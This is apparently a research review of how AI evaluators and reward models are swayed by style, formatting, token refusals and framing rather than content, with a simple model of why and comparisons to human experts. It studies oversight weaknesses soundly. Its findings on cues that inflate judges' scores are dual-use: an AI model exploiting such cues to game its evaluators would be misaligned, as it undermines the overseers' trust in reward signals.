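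These flips seem to be errors. People checked 100 of them and confirmed that 90 were errors, while the other ten came from wrong labels in the source data. But the replies came from four old models, and about 60% of the replies broke off mid-sentence, so the exact rates may not apply to the answers evaluators see today.

### The effect of a content-only rubric

GPT-4o-mini's weakness depended largely on its instructions. The general rubric already included instructions to judge content instead of tone, and a warning that a reply can begin by refusing and then supply harmful detail. A second, shorter rubric included instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. The token refusal flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts under the general rubric, but only 1.7% under the shorter one.

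Only the prompt changed, so the model must already have been able to recognise most of the harmful content. It is unclear why the second rubric worked so much better, because the two differ in length and wording as well as emphasis. The second rubric may also have made the model slightly too strict. When a stern lecture followed a refusal, GPT-4o-mini wrongly changed 2.3% of its verdicts to "unsafe", compared with 0.4% under the general rubric, a difference of only a few replies.

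A content-only rubric suits questions that the content can settle, such as whether a reply gives usable instructions for a crime, but it is less suitable for advice to a distressed person, because a cold or alarming tone can do harm. Financial advice raises a similar difficulty. Vishnubhotla and colleagues produced ten restyled versions of each advice answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on them agreed only 78% of the time. But some versions stated their conclusions more cautiously, and a reader might reasonably consider those safer.

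### Everyday moral disputes

The safety studies mostly concern content that nearly everyone would call harmful. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) examines less clear-cut cases, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post and up to 11 edited versions of it. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

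Small edits had little effect. When the researchers removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, 7.5% of verdicts changed. They attribute this largely to noise, because their noise floor, the share of posts on which three repeated runs were not unanimous, averaged 8.3%. But a single new run would differ from the majority verdict less often, probably on about 3 to 6% of posts, so the edits may have had a slight effect of their own.

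Changing the narrator's point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%, and a first-person version changed 21.3%. But the original posts were already in the first person, so point of view can't explain the second figure. The first-person version also replaced the forum's vocabulary with a question about whether the narrator was "at fault". Someone can be at fault in a quarrel without deserving the forum's ruder label, so the changed verdicts may be reasonable answers to a different question. Much of the point-of-view effect may therefore come from this rewording. van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that their rewrites could subtly change how intentional an act seemed, or how close the people were.

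The largest changes came from how the researchers asked for a verdict, which they tested on 100 unedited posts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, the part of the input that usually holds a developer's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the researchers gave no instructions and inferred a verdict from the model's free-form advice, 55% differed from the original.

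That last figure is uncertain because in 21% of cases the free-form advice contained no clear verdict, and two people who classified a sample of the advice into the five categories agreed on only 66% of it. The sample also contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, which gave unstable kinds more weight than they have in the full collection. We therefore can't compare these rates directly with the 24.3% for point of view.

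Still, the changes were in a consistent direction. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9% when they simply responded to the post. A model may be more sympathetic to the narrator when the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict first. Anyone who uses such a model as an evaluator therefore decides many borderline verdicts by choosing the prompt, perhaps without realising it.

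When the researchers added a sentence in which narrators defended their own conduct, the models became slightly more likely to blame them. Reports that other people had criticised the narrator also increased blame, but such reports are arguably relevant evidence as well as pressure.

### Does capability help?

Neither of the two main 2026 studies was designed to detect a trend with capability. Zhou and colleagues used each company's small or mid-priced models as general evaluators and left out the strongest ones. van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four main models came from four companies. Because company, size, age and training all vary together in such panels, the results can show that a weakness exists and that some evaluators avoid it, but not how much of the difference is due to capability. Changing the rubric for GPT-4o-mini made almost as much difference as replacing the model with Claude.

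Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant provide a better comparison, because they tested larger and smaller models from the same families. The table shows how strongly each model favoured answers with an apology. Negative numbers mean the apology counted against an answer.

| Larger / smaller model | Near-identical pairs | Shift in win rate, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B / 8B | 66 / 48 | 6 / 12 |
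| Command R Plus / Command R | −2 / −49 | 1 / −8 |
| Mistral Large / Mixtral 8x7B | 39 / 40 | 1 / 5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet / Haiku | 46 / 67 | 4 / 10 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o mini | 83 / 76 | 13 / 12 |

On ordinary pairs, the apology influenced the larger model less than the smaller one in four of the five families. This is the best sign in these studies that size helps with a safety-related cue. But on near-identical pairs, the larger Llama and GPT models were more susceptible than the smaller ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which is not in the table, was the most susceptible of all 11 models on both tests. In three families, answer order also influenced the larger model more on ordinary pairs. All of these models are more than two years old.

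Agreement with people shows a clearer trend. In the same study, larger models generally agreed with human safety annotators more often than smaller ones, but agreement ranged only from 62 to 71%. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between a model's preferences and average human preferences shrank slowly, by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size (a power law with exponent −0.10).

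An evaluator can agree with people more often and still change its conclusions when the presentation changes. Agreement with people and resistance to framing can improve at very different rates. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that a 31-billion-parameter evaluator of moral arguments was much less affected by answer order than a 4-billion-parameter one but matched human preferences only slightly more often.

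Recent models look steadier in some tests. Kilov and colleagues gave eight of them 1,000 moral cases, with and without distractions such as emotional stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat history. The distractions often changed how many morally relevant features a model listed, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same. However, a model can identify the same features and still weigh them differently, which might help explain why other researchers have reached a bleaker conclusion. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that Shaw and others found irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly unambiguous cases.

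Zhu and Lazar themselves argue that such sceptical work underrates the models. They asked models to write rubrics for analysing moral dilemmas and compared the results with rubrics by philosophers. Another model judged that three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' content, while four much smaller models covered 81 to 86%. Even weak models often seem to know which considerations matter, so this knowledge probably isn't what separates evaluators that resist framing from those that don't.

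The evidence on reasoning is limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models with reasoning on and off. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten paraphrased scenarios. Reasoning didn't improve consistency, and two models that were fully consistent without reasoning each gave different verdicts on one pair with it. Ten pairs are too few for firm conclusions, since a score of nine is compatible with a true consistency rate as low as about 55%.

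van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried four reasoning models and found that 19.4% of their verdicts changed with the way of asking, only a little below the rates for the ordinary models. In contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which showed no measurable weakness in the study by Zhou and colleagues, reasons before it answers. Its developers built it specifically to screen for harm, so reasoning may not be what made it robust.

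Evaluators' verdicts are least stable where the right verdict is least clear. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, edits most often changed verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, and were especially likely to change verdicts on posts that had produced varied verdicts on repeated runs. Without reasoning, Madur's five models agreed unanimously on 79 of 100 scenarios, but their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance. If greater capability makes verdicts more stable mainly by helping evaluators find the right answer, we should expect the most improvement on recognisable harms, such as working malware. We have less reason to expect improvement on disputes that divide thoughtful people, because these may have no settled answer.

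## Why might more capability bring expert judgement?

The case for optimism is that evaluators rely on style mostly when they can't check the content. A reader who can't follow a proof may judge it by how confident it sounds, while a mathematician can look for mistakes. If today's AI evaluators often can't check what they are judging, greater capability should let them do so. This would explain why they have improved most on questions with a clear answer. However, experiments on people suggest that expertise reduces the influence of style mainly within the expert's own field, and that even informed audiences weigh style heavily when asked for their overall impression.

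### The argument

Researchers often assume that more capable models judge better, but they argue for it less often. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) describes a model trained to detect biased verdicts. The training prompt includes, as background, the assumption that larger models tend to reason better and so judge more reliably, while smaller ones are more prone to bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) is critical of AI evaluators but accepts the weaker claim that a model's performance on a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task.

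In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe, for example, that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike adds the example of competitive sport, where spectators can see who is winning even if they can't play as well as the players. If this holds in general, an evaluator doesn't need to be more capable than the policy to find the mistakes in its answers.

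Leike writes about supervising AI, not about bias towards style, but the two arguments fit together. Style is indirect evidence of quality, and indirect evidence matters less as direct evidence improves. Greater capability improves the direct evidence, and checking an answer takes less capability than writing one. Better checking would make all style cues redundant at once, including those nobody had thought to test, so developers would not have to identify and correct for each one.

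The sporting example also shows where the argument might fail. Football spectators have a scoreboard, but in figure skating the judges' opinions are the score, and people often dispute them.

### A small model

A simple calculation illustrates the argument precisely, though nobody has fitted it to a real evaluator. Suppose the true quality of answers, q, has a variance of 1. The evaluator never observes q, only a content reading, which equals q plus random error with variance v, and a style cue, which equals q plus random error with variance 1. The two errors are independent of each other and of q, and all three are normally distributed.

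The best estimate of q weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The content reading has precision 1/v and the style cue has precision 1. What the evaluator knows about answers in general also has precision 1, and it pulls every estimate towards the average. Dividing each precision by the total gives the weights:

weight on style = 1 / (2 + 1/v)

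weight on content = (1/v) / (2 + 1/v)

| Error in the content reading (v) | Weight on content | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | about 0.01 |

The style weight divided by the content weight is v, so a one-unit lead in style offsets a content reading that is v units lower. Suppose answer B's content reading is 0.2 units lower than answer A's, but B is one unit more polished. B wins if v is 1, because its polish offsets a full unit of content, but A wins if v is 0.1, because the polish then offsets only 0.1 units.

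Relying on style is rational in this model, because an evaluator that ignored it when v was 1 would make larger errors on average. But the weight on style is above zero whenever v is, so if two answers have the same content reading, the more polished one wins however small v is. This matches the earlier finding that evaluators still favour formatting or length when the answers are about equally good.

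An evaluator could also learn that style is poor evidence. If the error in the style cue had a variance of 10 instead of 1, the weight on style at v = 1 would drop from 0.33 to about 0.05, without the evaluator getting any better at checking. A well-informed evaluator would discount a language model's polish, even on questions the evaluator couldn't answer itself.

The model rests on three assumptions that favour the optimist. The first is that the evaluator is trying to estimate true quality, whereas a real one may have learned from preferences that reward style. The second is that it knows how reliable each piece of evidence is. The third is that style doesn't affect its reading of the content. If a confident tone makes a faulty step look sound, style has distorted that reading, and an evaluator that trusts its reading more will give more weight to the error.

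An evaluator can also depart from the intended criteria, and reading the answer better wouldn't correct that. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites research by Hu and others in which language models frequently applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

### What the model predicts

The size of v depends on the question as well as the evaluator. The same evaluator may have a v near zero for arithmetic and a large v for a business plan. As evaluators improve, their sensitivity to style should therefore fade on questions they can check and persist on the rest.

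Several of the results described earlier fit this prediction. The newest evaluators made large gains on JudgeBench's objective questions, and reasoning protected DeepSeek-R1 from false endorsements much better in mathematics than in history.

Some apparent biases may also be ordinary errors on hard questions. Evaluators sometimes prefer their own wrong answers to another model's correct ones, which looks like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often this happens with how often the evaluator prefers an equally wrong answer from a different model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. The rest reflects difficulty in judging the question, which greater capability could plausibly reduce. Studies of style could similarly compare the effect of a stylistic cue on questions that an evaluator can and can't solve.

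*RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines more directly why AI evaluators misgrade solutions by real students, which are often less polished than those by language models. The researchers took 72 solutions that an evaluator had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the students' logic. The evaluator still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points and gave only 2.8% exactly the right grade, which suggests that untidy presentation had not caused most of the errors.

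These were the worst cases, so luck alone would probably have brought some improvement, which makes the small change more telling. The evaluators seem to have had trouble following the students' reasoning. This supports the optimist's view that the content reading is the weak point. It also shows that v can be large in a subject with definite answers, because an evaluator that can solve a problem may still fail to follow someone else's unusual attempt.

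### A test on research ideas

SciStyleBench, from *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests the prediction on research ideas, whose quality is hard to check. It contains 15 versions of each of 600 ideas taken from papers at two machine learning conferences. Some versions change only the style, for instance by adding grand claims or a more confident tone. Others change the substance by adding useful detail, introducing a logical flaw, or removing the support for the idea while keeping the persuasive wording. Evaluators scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

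They scored the ideas with no background literature, with papers from the idea's general field, and with the titles and abstracts of 50 papers chosen for that idea. Literature should help an evaluator check an idea, especially its novelty, so the model predicts that access to literature will make the scores less sensitive to style and more sensitive to substance.

The table shows how the four general-purpose evaluators performed without literature and with the papers chosen for each idea. "Style shift" is the average change in score, in either direction, between a neutral paraphrase and a restyled version. "Substance recognised" is the share of pairs in which the stronger version scored higher. The last column is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscored a weak one with persuasive packaging. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the other rows.

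| Evaluator | Style shift | Substance recognised | Strong plain idea wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 → 0.66 | 86% → 84% | 94% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 → 0.17 | 2% → 11% | 1% → 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 → 0.27 | 51% → 42% | 63% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 76% → 40% | 75% → 42% |
| Average | 0.73 → 0.32 | 54% → 44% | 58% → 53% |

With the literature, the average style shift fell by more than half, as predicted, but recognition of substance also fell, contrary to the prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the clearest example. Its style shift dropped by more than half, and its ability to tell strong ideas from weak ones fell by nearly half. In the model, better checking reduces the weight on style by increasing the weight on content, but here most of the evaluators gave more similar scores to everything.

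On papers from the general field, OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review papers, had a style shift of only 0.08, but it never scored the stronger version higher. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse and warn against treating low sensitivity to style as robustness.

The larger Qwen model was also less swayed by style than the smaller one, but it was worse at recognising substance (51% against 86% without literature). This counts against the optimistic view, though ties may explain part of the gap. Ties count as failures on this measure, so an evaluator that gives many ideas the same score will do badly even if it rarely prefers the weaker idea. For the same reason, guessing wouldn't be expected to score 50%.

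The style shifts probably overstate the bias. Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.19 points on average, and a change in writing can make an idea clearer. Without clarity, the average shift for these evaluators would fall from 0.57 to about 0.41. The measure also ignores the direction of each change, so random variation adds to it instead of cancelling out. Two people who checked a sample of the restyled versions also thought that about one in ten differed from the original in quality.

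Feasibility scores moved by 0.70 points, the second-largest shift. That fits the prediction, because it is hard to know whether a method will work without trying it. It also suggests that giving evaluators the literature was a poor test of better checking, since fifty abstracts may show that someone has had the idea before but seldom show whether it would work. SciStyleBench therefore supports the claim that style matters where evaluators can't check the content, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they could.

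The evaluators could recognise more than their scores suggested. Ji and colleagues trained a small additional model to identify a text's style and give the evaluator guidance on discounting it. Recognition of substance rose from 50% to 76% on average across the general-purpose evaluators and all three settings, and strong ideas in plain prose won 90% of the time instead of 55%. The style shift fell only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50. Prompting the evaluators to think about style helped much less. The additional model was trained on the same kinds of rewriting that it later identified, so it may not do as well with unfamiliar ones.

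None of these evaluators is among the strongest models available, so the strongest might not make the same mistakes. The mistakes still matter in practice, because restyling all 600 ideas changed about 16% of the top 30, and a laboratory that funded only the top 30 would have funded some different research.

### Human experts within their field

Optimists cite human experts as proof that ability overcomes style. The best supporting evidence comes from an experiment Deena Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. Participants rated how satisfying they found explanations of psychological phenomena. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* recounts that good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones just restated the finding. Each explanation appeared with or without a statement about the brain that added nothing to it.

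Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to the novices and the students, so a single course was evidently not enough to prevent this. The irrelevant neuroscience did not impress the experts, who liked good explanations less when they included it.

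General reasoning ability may not be enough either. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments with 385 college students, which also measured how analytically the students thought. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings of both good and circular explanations, and thinking more analytically did not reduce this effect. The two studies suggest that people who resisted the effect did so because they knew the subject well enough to see that the added neuroscience was irrelevant.

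The comparison with AI isn't perfect. A statement about the brain is content as well as style, although the content is irrelevant. The novices also had a reason to be impressed, since most neuroscience in explanations of behaviour is presumably there because someone thought it relevant.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

Professionals are much easier to mislead with style outside their own field. In a study published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They coached him to lecture on game theory and the education of doctors warmly and humorously, but with invented words, contradictions and conclusions that did not follow. *Bias, the Brain, and Student Evaluations of Teaching* (Merritt, 2008) reports that 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and other professionals or graduate students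 heard the lecture, either live or on video. Their ratings were overwhelmingly positive, and some praised the "good analysis of subject". *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) reports that nobody realised the lecture was nonsense.

The listeners were educated but were not specialists in mathematical game theory. They also heard a misleading introduction, answered a questionnaire that offered only yes or no, and had no sensible lecture for comparison. The Dr. Fox study is therefore good evidence that general education doesn't guarantee resistance to style, but weak evidence about specialists.

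Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the experiment with the original film four decades later, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). They removed the introduction, offered a wider range of answers and warned participants that people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. According to *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014), they even showed the film to graduate students who had been taught game theory. Every group still rated the lecture favourably.

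Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything, and almost all said no. The students had enjoyed the performance and knew it had taught them nothing, but they had little opportunity to say they had learned nothing until they were asked directly. Similarly, a content-only rubric removed most of GPT-4o-mini's preference for token refusals.

An early follow-up with 207 students found a different problem. According to its abstract, reprinted in Discover, students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but the amount of content made no difference to the ratings when the delivery was charming. The small model above can't produce this result, because its weight on content stays the same however polished the answer is. Strong style seems to have stopped students from using what they had noticed about the content. If AI evaluators work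 this way, tests with mild changes of style will underestimate the effect of extreme ones.

The same study also gives a reason not to dismiss style. Students who saw the charming lectures scored higher on a test of the material, so the delivery had helped them learn.

### Crowd workers, experts and models

Wu and Aji compared how people and AI evaluators judged the same answers. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the versions varied in length, language errors and factual errors. The evaluators, who compared the answers in pairs, were 377 crowd workers, 20 people whom the researchers called experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji used the results to give each version an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses that is also used to rank chess players.

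A version rated d points above another is expected to win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The table uses this formula to show how often each group would prefer a correct answer to a fluent one with several major factual errors. The wrong answer is about 100 words long. The correct one is either equally long and fluent, about half as long, or full of grammatical mistakes.

| Evaluator | Correct, equally long and fluent | Correct but short | Correct but ungrammatical |
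|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 59% | 42% | 49% |
| Experts | 83% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 79% | 37% |
| Claude-1 | 88% | 60% | 39% |

The crowd workers hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, and they slightly preferred the long wrong answer to the short correct one. The experts did much better in all three comparisons. GPT-4 was the best at rejecting false answers when the writing was equally good, but it preferred the fluent falsehoods to a correct answer in bad English. The experts barely penalised bad grammar, so GPT-4's better checking did not make it less sensitive to style than they were.

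GPT-4's instructions explain part of this. When Wu and Aji asked it to rate accuracy alone, its ratings implied a 78% chance of preferring the ungrammatical correct answer, up from 37%. But it still rated that answer well below an equally accurate one in good English. This looks like the case in which style affects how the evaluator reads the content, although bad grammar can also make a claim harder to understand.

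These models are more than three years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The human evidence is also limited. The "experts" were people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the questions covered general topics such as coping with stress. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so each version appeared in as few as 28 comparisons. They spent about two minutes on each pair, and Wu and Aji observe that people seldom checked facts unless an error was glaring. Their advantage over crowd workers may therefore come as much from care as from expertise.

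### When experience produces expertise

Long experience in a profession doesn't always produce reliable judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the field is regular enough for people to learn what predicts what and they have had plenty of practice with good feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers generally don't, even after many years.

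Trial judges may be another example. Merritt argues that the most experienced decision makers can show the same biases as students rating their teachers, and cites research on how defendants' facial features influenced criminal sentences. Judges get a lot of practice, but they rarely find out whether a sentence was right. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) raises a similar concern about medicine, that when clinicians compare two answers, the one they prefer may not be the safer one if fluency, formatting or a confident tone helps it win. A clinician who only compares answers never sees what happens to a patient who follows the advice.

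If AI evaluators learn in a similar way, more capability should bring them closest to expert judgement in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can show that a verdict was wrong. Feedback on research ideas is slower and noisier, and there is almost none for everyday moral disputes.

AI evaluators may not share the limits of human experts. A psychiatrist has no time to master game theory, but one model can know both subjects, so a far more capable evaluator would seldom have to judge a subject it doesn't know, as Dr. Fox's audience did. It could also make more questions checkable, for instance by running an author's code or reading every paper that an answer cites. These advantages should reduce v across a wide range of subjects, but they help less when the only real check on a research idea is an expensive experiment.

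## Does sensitivity to style come from human data and preference training?

Sensitivity to style comes partly from human data and preference training. Reward models learn from records of which answer was preferred, and those records favour some style cues. When developers change the records, they change how much the cues affect the model's judgments, and can even reverse the effect. If the records favour style, a more capable evaluator trained on them will learn that preference more accurately, so capability alone won't remove it. Developers can train or edit away much of a known bias, but a model trained on the corrected scores may then exploit a different cue.

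### A biased target

The simple model of an evaluator with a noisy content reading assumed that the evaluator was estimating true quality, q. A reward model learns to predict labels instead, and the people who supply them may like polish for its own sake. Suppose the training target is q + 0.2s, where s is the style cue. The evaluator observes s directly, so its best estimate of the target is its old estimate of q plus 0.2s. The weight on content stays the same and the weight on style rises by 0.2:

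weight on style = 1 / (2 + 1/v) + 0.2

| Error in the content reading (v) | Weight on content | Weight on style, unbiased target | Weight on style, biased target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | about 0.01 | 0.21 |

As the evaluator gets better at reading content, the weight on style levels off at 0.2 instead of falling to zero. In the earlier example, the more polished answer B lost to answer A once v fell to 0.1. With the biased target, B still wins narrowly when v is 0.01. The evaluator's predictions of the labels keep getting more accurate, so a developer who tests it on more labels from the same source will see only improvement.

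This can happen even with careful labellers. Like the evaluator in the model, a sensible labeller who can't fully check an answer gives some weight to polish. If the labeller reads content with an error of 0.2, they would weight style one-fifth as much as content. This matches the biased target above, except for its scale and some random error. An evaluator that reads content better than the labeller no longer needs polish to judge the answer, but training still rewards it for predicting the labeller's choice.

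The argument applies most directly to reward models. A prompted judge has usually had preference training too, but its prompt can set criteria other than what people prefer. This may be why a content-only rubric helped GPT-4o-mini so much.

### What the labels favour

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for style preferences in Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many leading open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. These are correlations, so the formatted answers may have been better in other ways. People also didn't make all the choices, because Skywork includes OffsetBias, a dataset for which a language model wrote losing answers that look good but contain serious errors.

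The researchers had GPT-4o produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which both the models and the people strongly favoured. In Soumik's much smaller test, people picked markdown only 57% of the time, so it remains unclear how much of the preference for formatting is a bias.

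Across these pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data.

Counting verdicts may exaggerate this. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that had perfectly learned a 54.4% preference for jargon would give jargon a lead of only about 0.18 points. But if two answers were otherwise identical, the one with jargon would score higher every time, and a count of verdicts would show a 100% preference. A slight preference in the labels can look extreme in a test even if the model has learned it correctly, though the small lead still matters in training.

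If an evaluator favors style more than its training labels do, the excess is a learning error that a more capable evaluator might avoid. It would still learn whatever preference for style is in the labels.

### What happens when the labels change

Developers have tried to stop reward models from preferring long answers by curating their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models could choose the correct answer over a wrong one on elementary maths problems. The correct answer was either concise, at 171 words on average, or padded to 477. An older model chose correctly far more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to avoid rewarding wordiness, did worse when it was padded. Curating the data seems to have replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias against them, although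 the old and new models differ in other ways too.

Hedging had a more uniform effect. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer included the admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of 12 biases, allows a cleaner comparison because it includes two generations of Skywork reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The first changed 20.6% of its correct verdicts when the researchers added a misleading cue. The second, trained on more and better-filtered preference data, changed 11.4%. When the cue was attractive formatting, the rate fell from 46.8% to 20.4%. Better data are the most likely cause, since the underlying models were the same size and from the same family.

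### What the underlying model contributes

A reward model is built from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, so some of its preferences may predate its training on preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports such preferences in ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models favoured words about freedom and achievement more.

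The researchers then trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. A related gap between the underlying chat models grew with their size, which suggests that scale may not remove inherited preferences.

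These are preferences about values, and Christian and colleagues consider preference training effective at changing style and tone. They also ranked every possible first token by how differently a small Llama and a small Gemma chat model used it when answering the same question. The largest difference was in the markup for bold type, which Gemma used more. This difference in how the models write doesn't show how a reward model built on Gemma would judge bold type.

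Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping instruction data between models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a decision towards it. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their instruction data.

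Fine-tuning still made a considerable difference on one test, which measured whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of an argument's logic. Both models scored close to zero after pretraining, but after their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. The experiment also fine-tuned the models on example instructions and responses instead of preference labels, and it measured the models' own decisions, not their verdicts on other models' answers.

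*Deep and shallow biases in language models*, a 2026 study by Vo, Dang and colleagues, follows one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its whole training. The researchers gave versions of the model 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice and recorded a bias whenever one answer came up in more than 65% of 30 attempts. They called the bias deep if the answer persisted when they turned the request into everyday scenarios. One version named the monarch every time they asked for a random popular butterfly, and still named it in scenarios such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Its bias towards 42 as a random number was shallow, because it mostly disappeared in the scenarios.

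Deep biases affected 9.8% of requests after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Preference training raised the total from 35.8% to 46.2%. The next stage, which based rewards on checkable results instead of preferences, raised it again to 51.5%, so something besides preference labels also narrows a model's choices. Further fine-tuning for diversity reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, though shallow biases may have fallen more only because there were more of them to remove.

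Always naming the same butterfly is very different from preferring an answer because it has bullet points. JudgeBiasBench provides a more relevant comparison. It tested two second-generation Skywork reward models that share a training recipe but start from different language models, Llama and Qwen. Both changed 11.4% of their correct verdicts, and their rates were also similar for length (15.5% and 12.5%) and formatting (20.4% and 22.2%). In this one comparison, the choice of underlying model mattered much less for style than it did for values in the work of Christian and colleagues.

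### Training the bias out

If evaluators learn a preference for style from examples, other examples should be able to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues created new training pairs by adding a cue, such as jargon or extra length, to the losing answer. Fine-tuning reward models on these pairs reduced the rate at which they disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was large for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1) but small for length (3.4). Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did before fine-tuning.

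Zhou and colleagues obtained larger reductions. They had GPT-4o write answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed a particular cue, and they trained evaluators to reject these answers. The table compares the results with those of similar training without these answers. The last column gives accuracy after the new training, on the original pairs of answers and on the same pairs with a misleading cue added.

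| Evaluator | Flip rate | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Accuracy without → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% → 12.2% | 60.9% → 58.3% | 75.5% → 80.5% |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 9.3% | 60.6% → 56.6% | 77.2% → 83.7% |
| Judge that writes out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% → 10.8% | 53.4% → 49.7% | 72.1% → 77.4% |

The flip rates fell by about half or more, but accuracy on JudgeBench's objective questions also fell by three to four points. The last column is harder to explain, because an evaluator that ignored the cues should do about equally well with and without them, and all three did better with them. They may have learned that a prominent cue marks a bad answer, because in the new training data it nearly always did. The benchmark also attaches its style cues to the worse answer, so this shortcut would raise their scores. The remaining test pairs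 may also have been easier, because the researchers used a strong model to discard pairs in which the cue had changed which answer was better. But overcorrection does happen in the newer reward models that penalise long answers.

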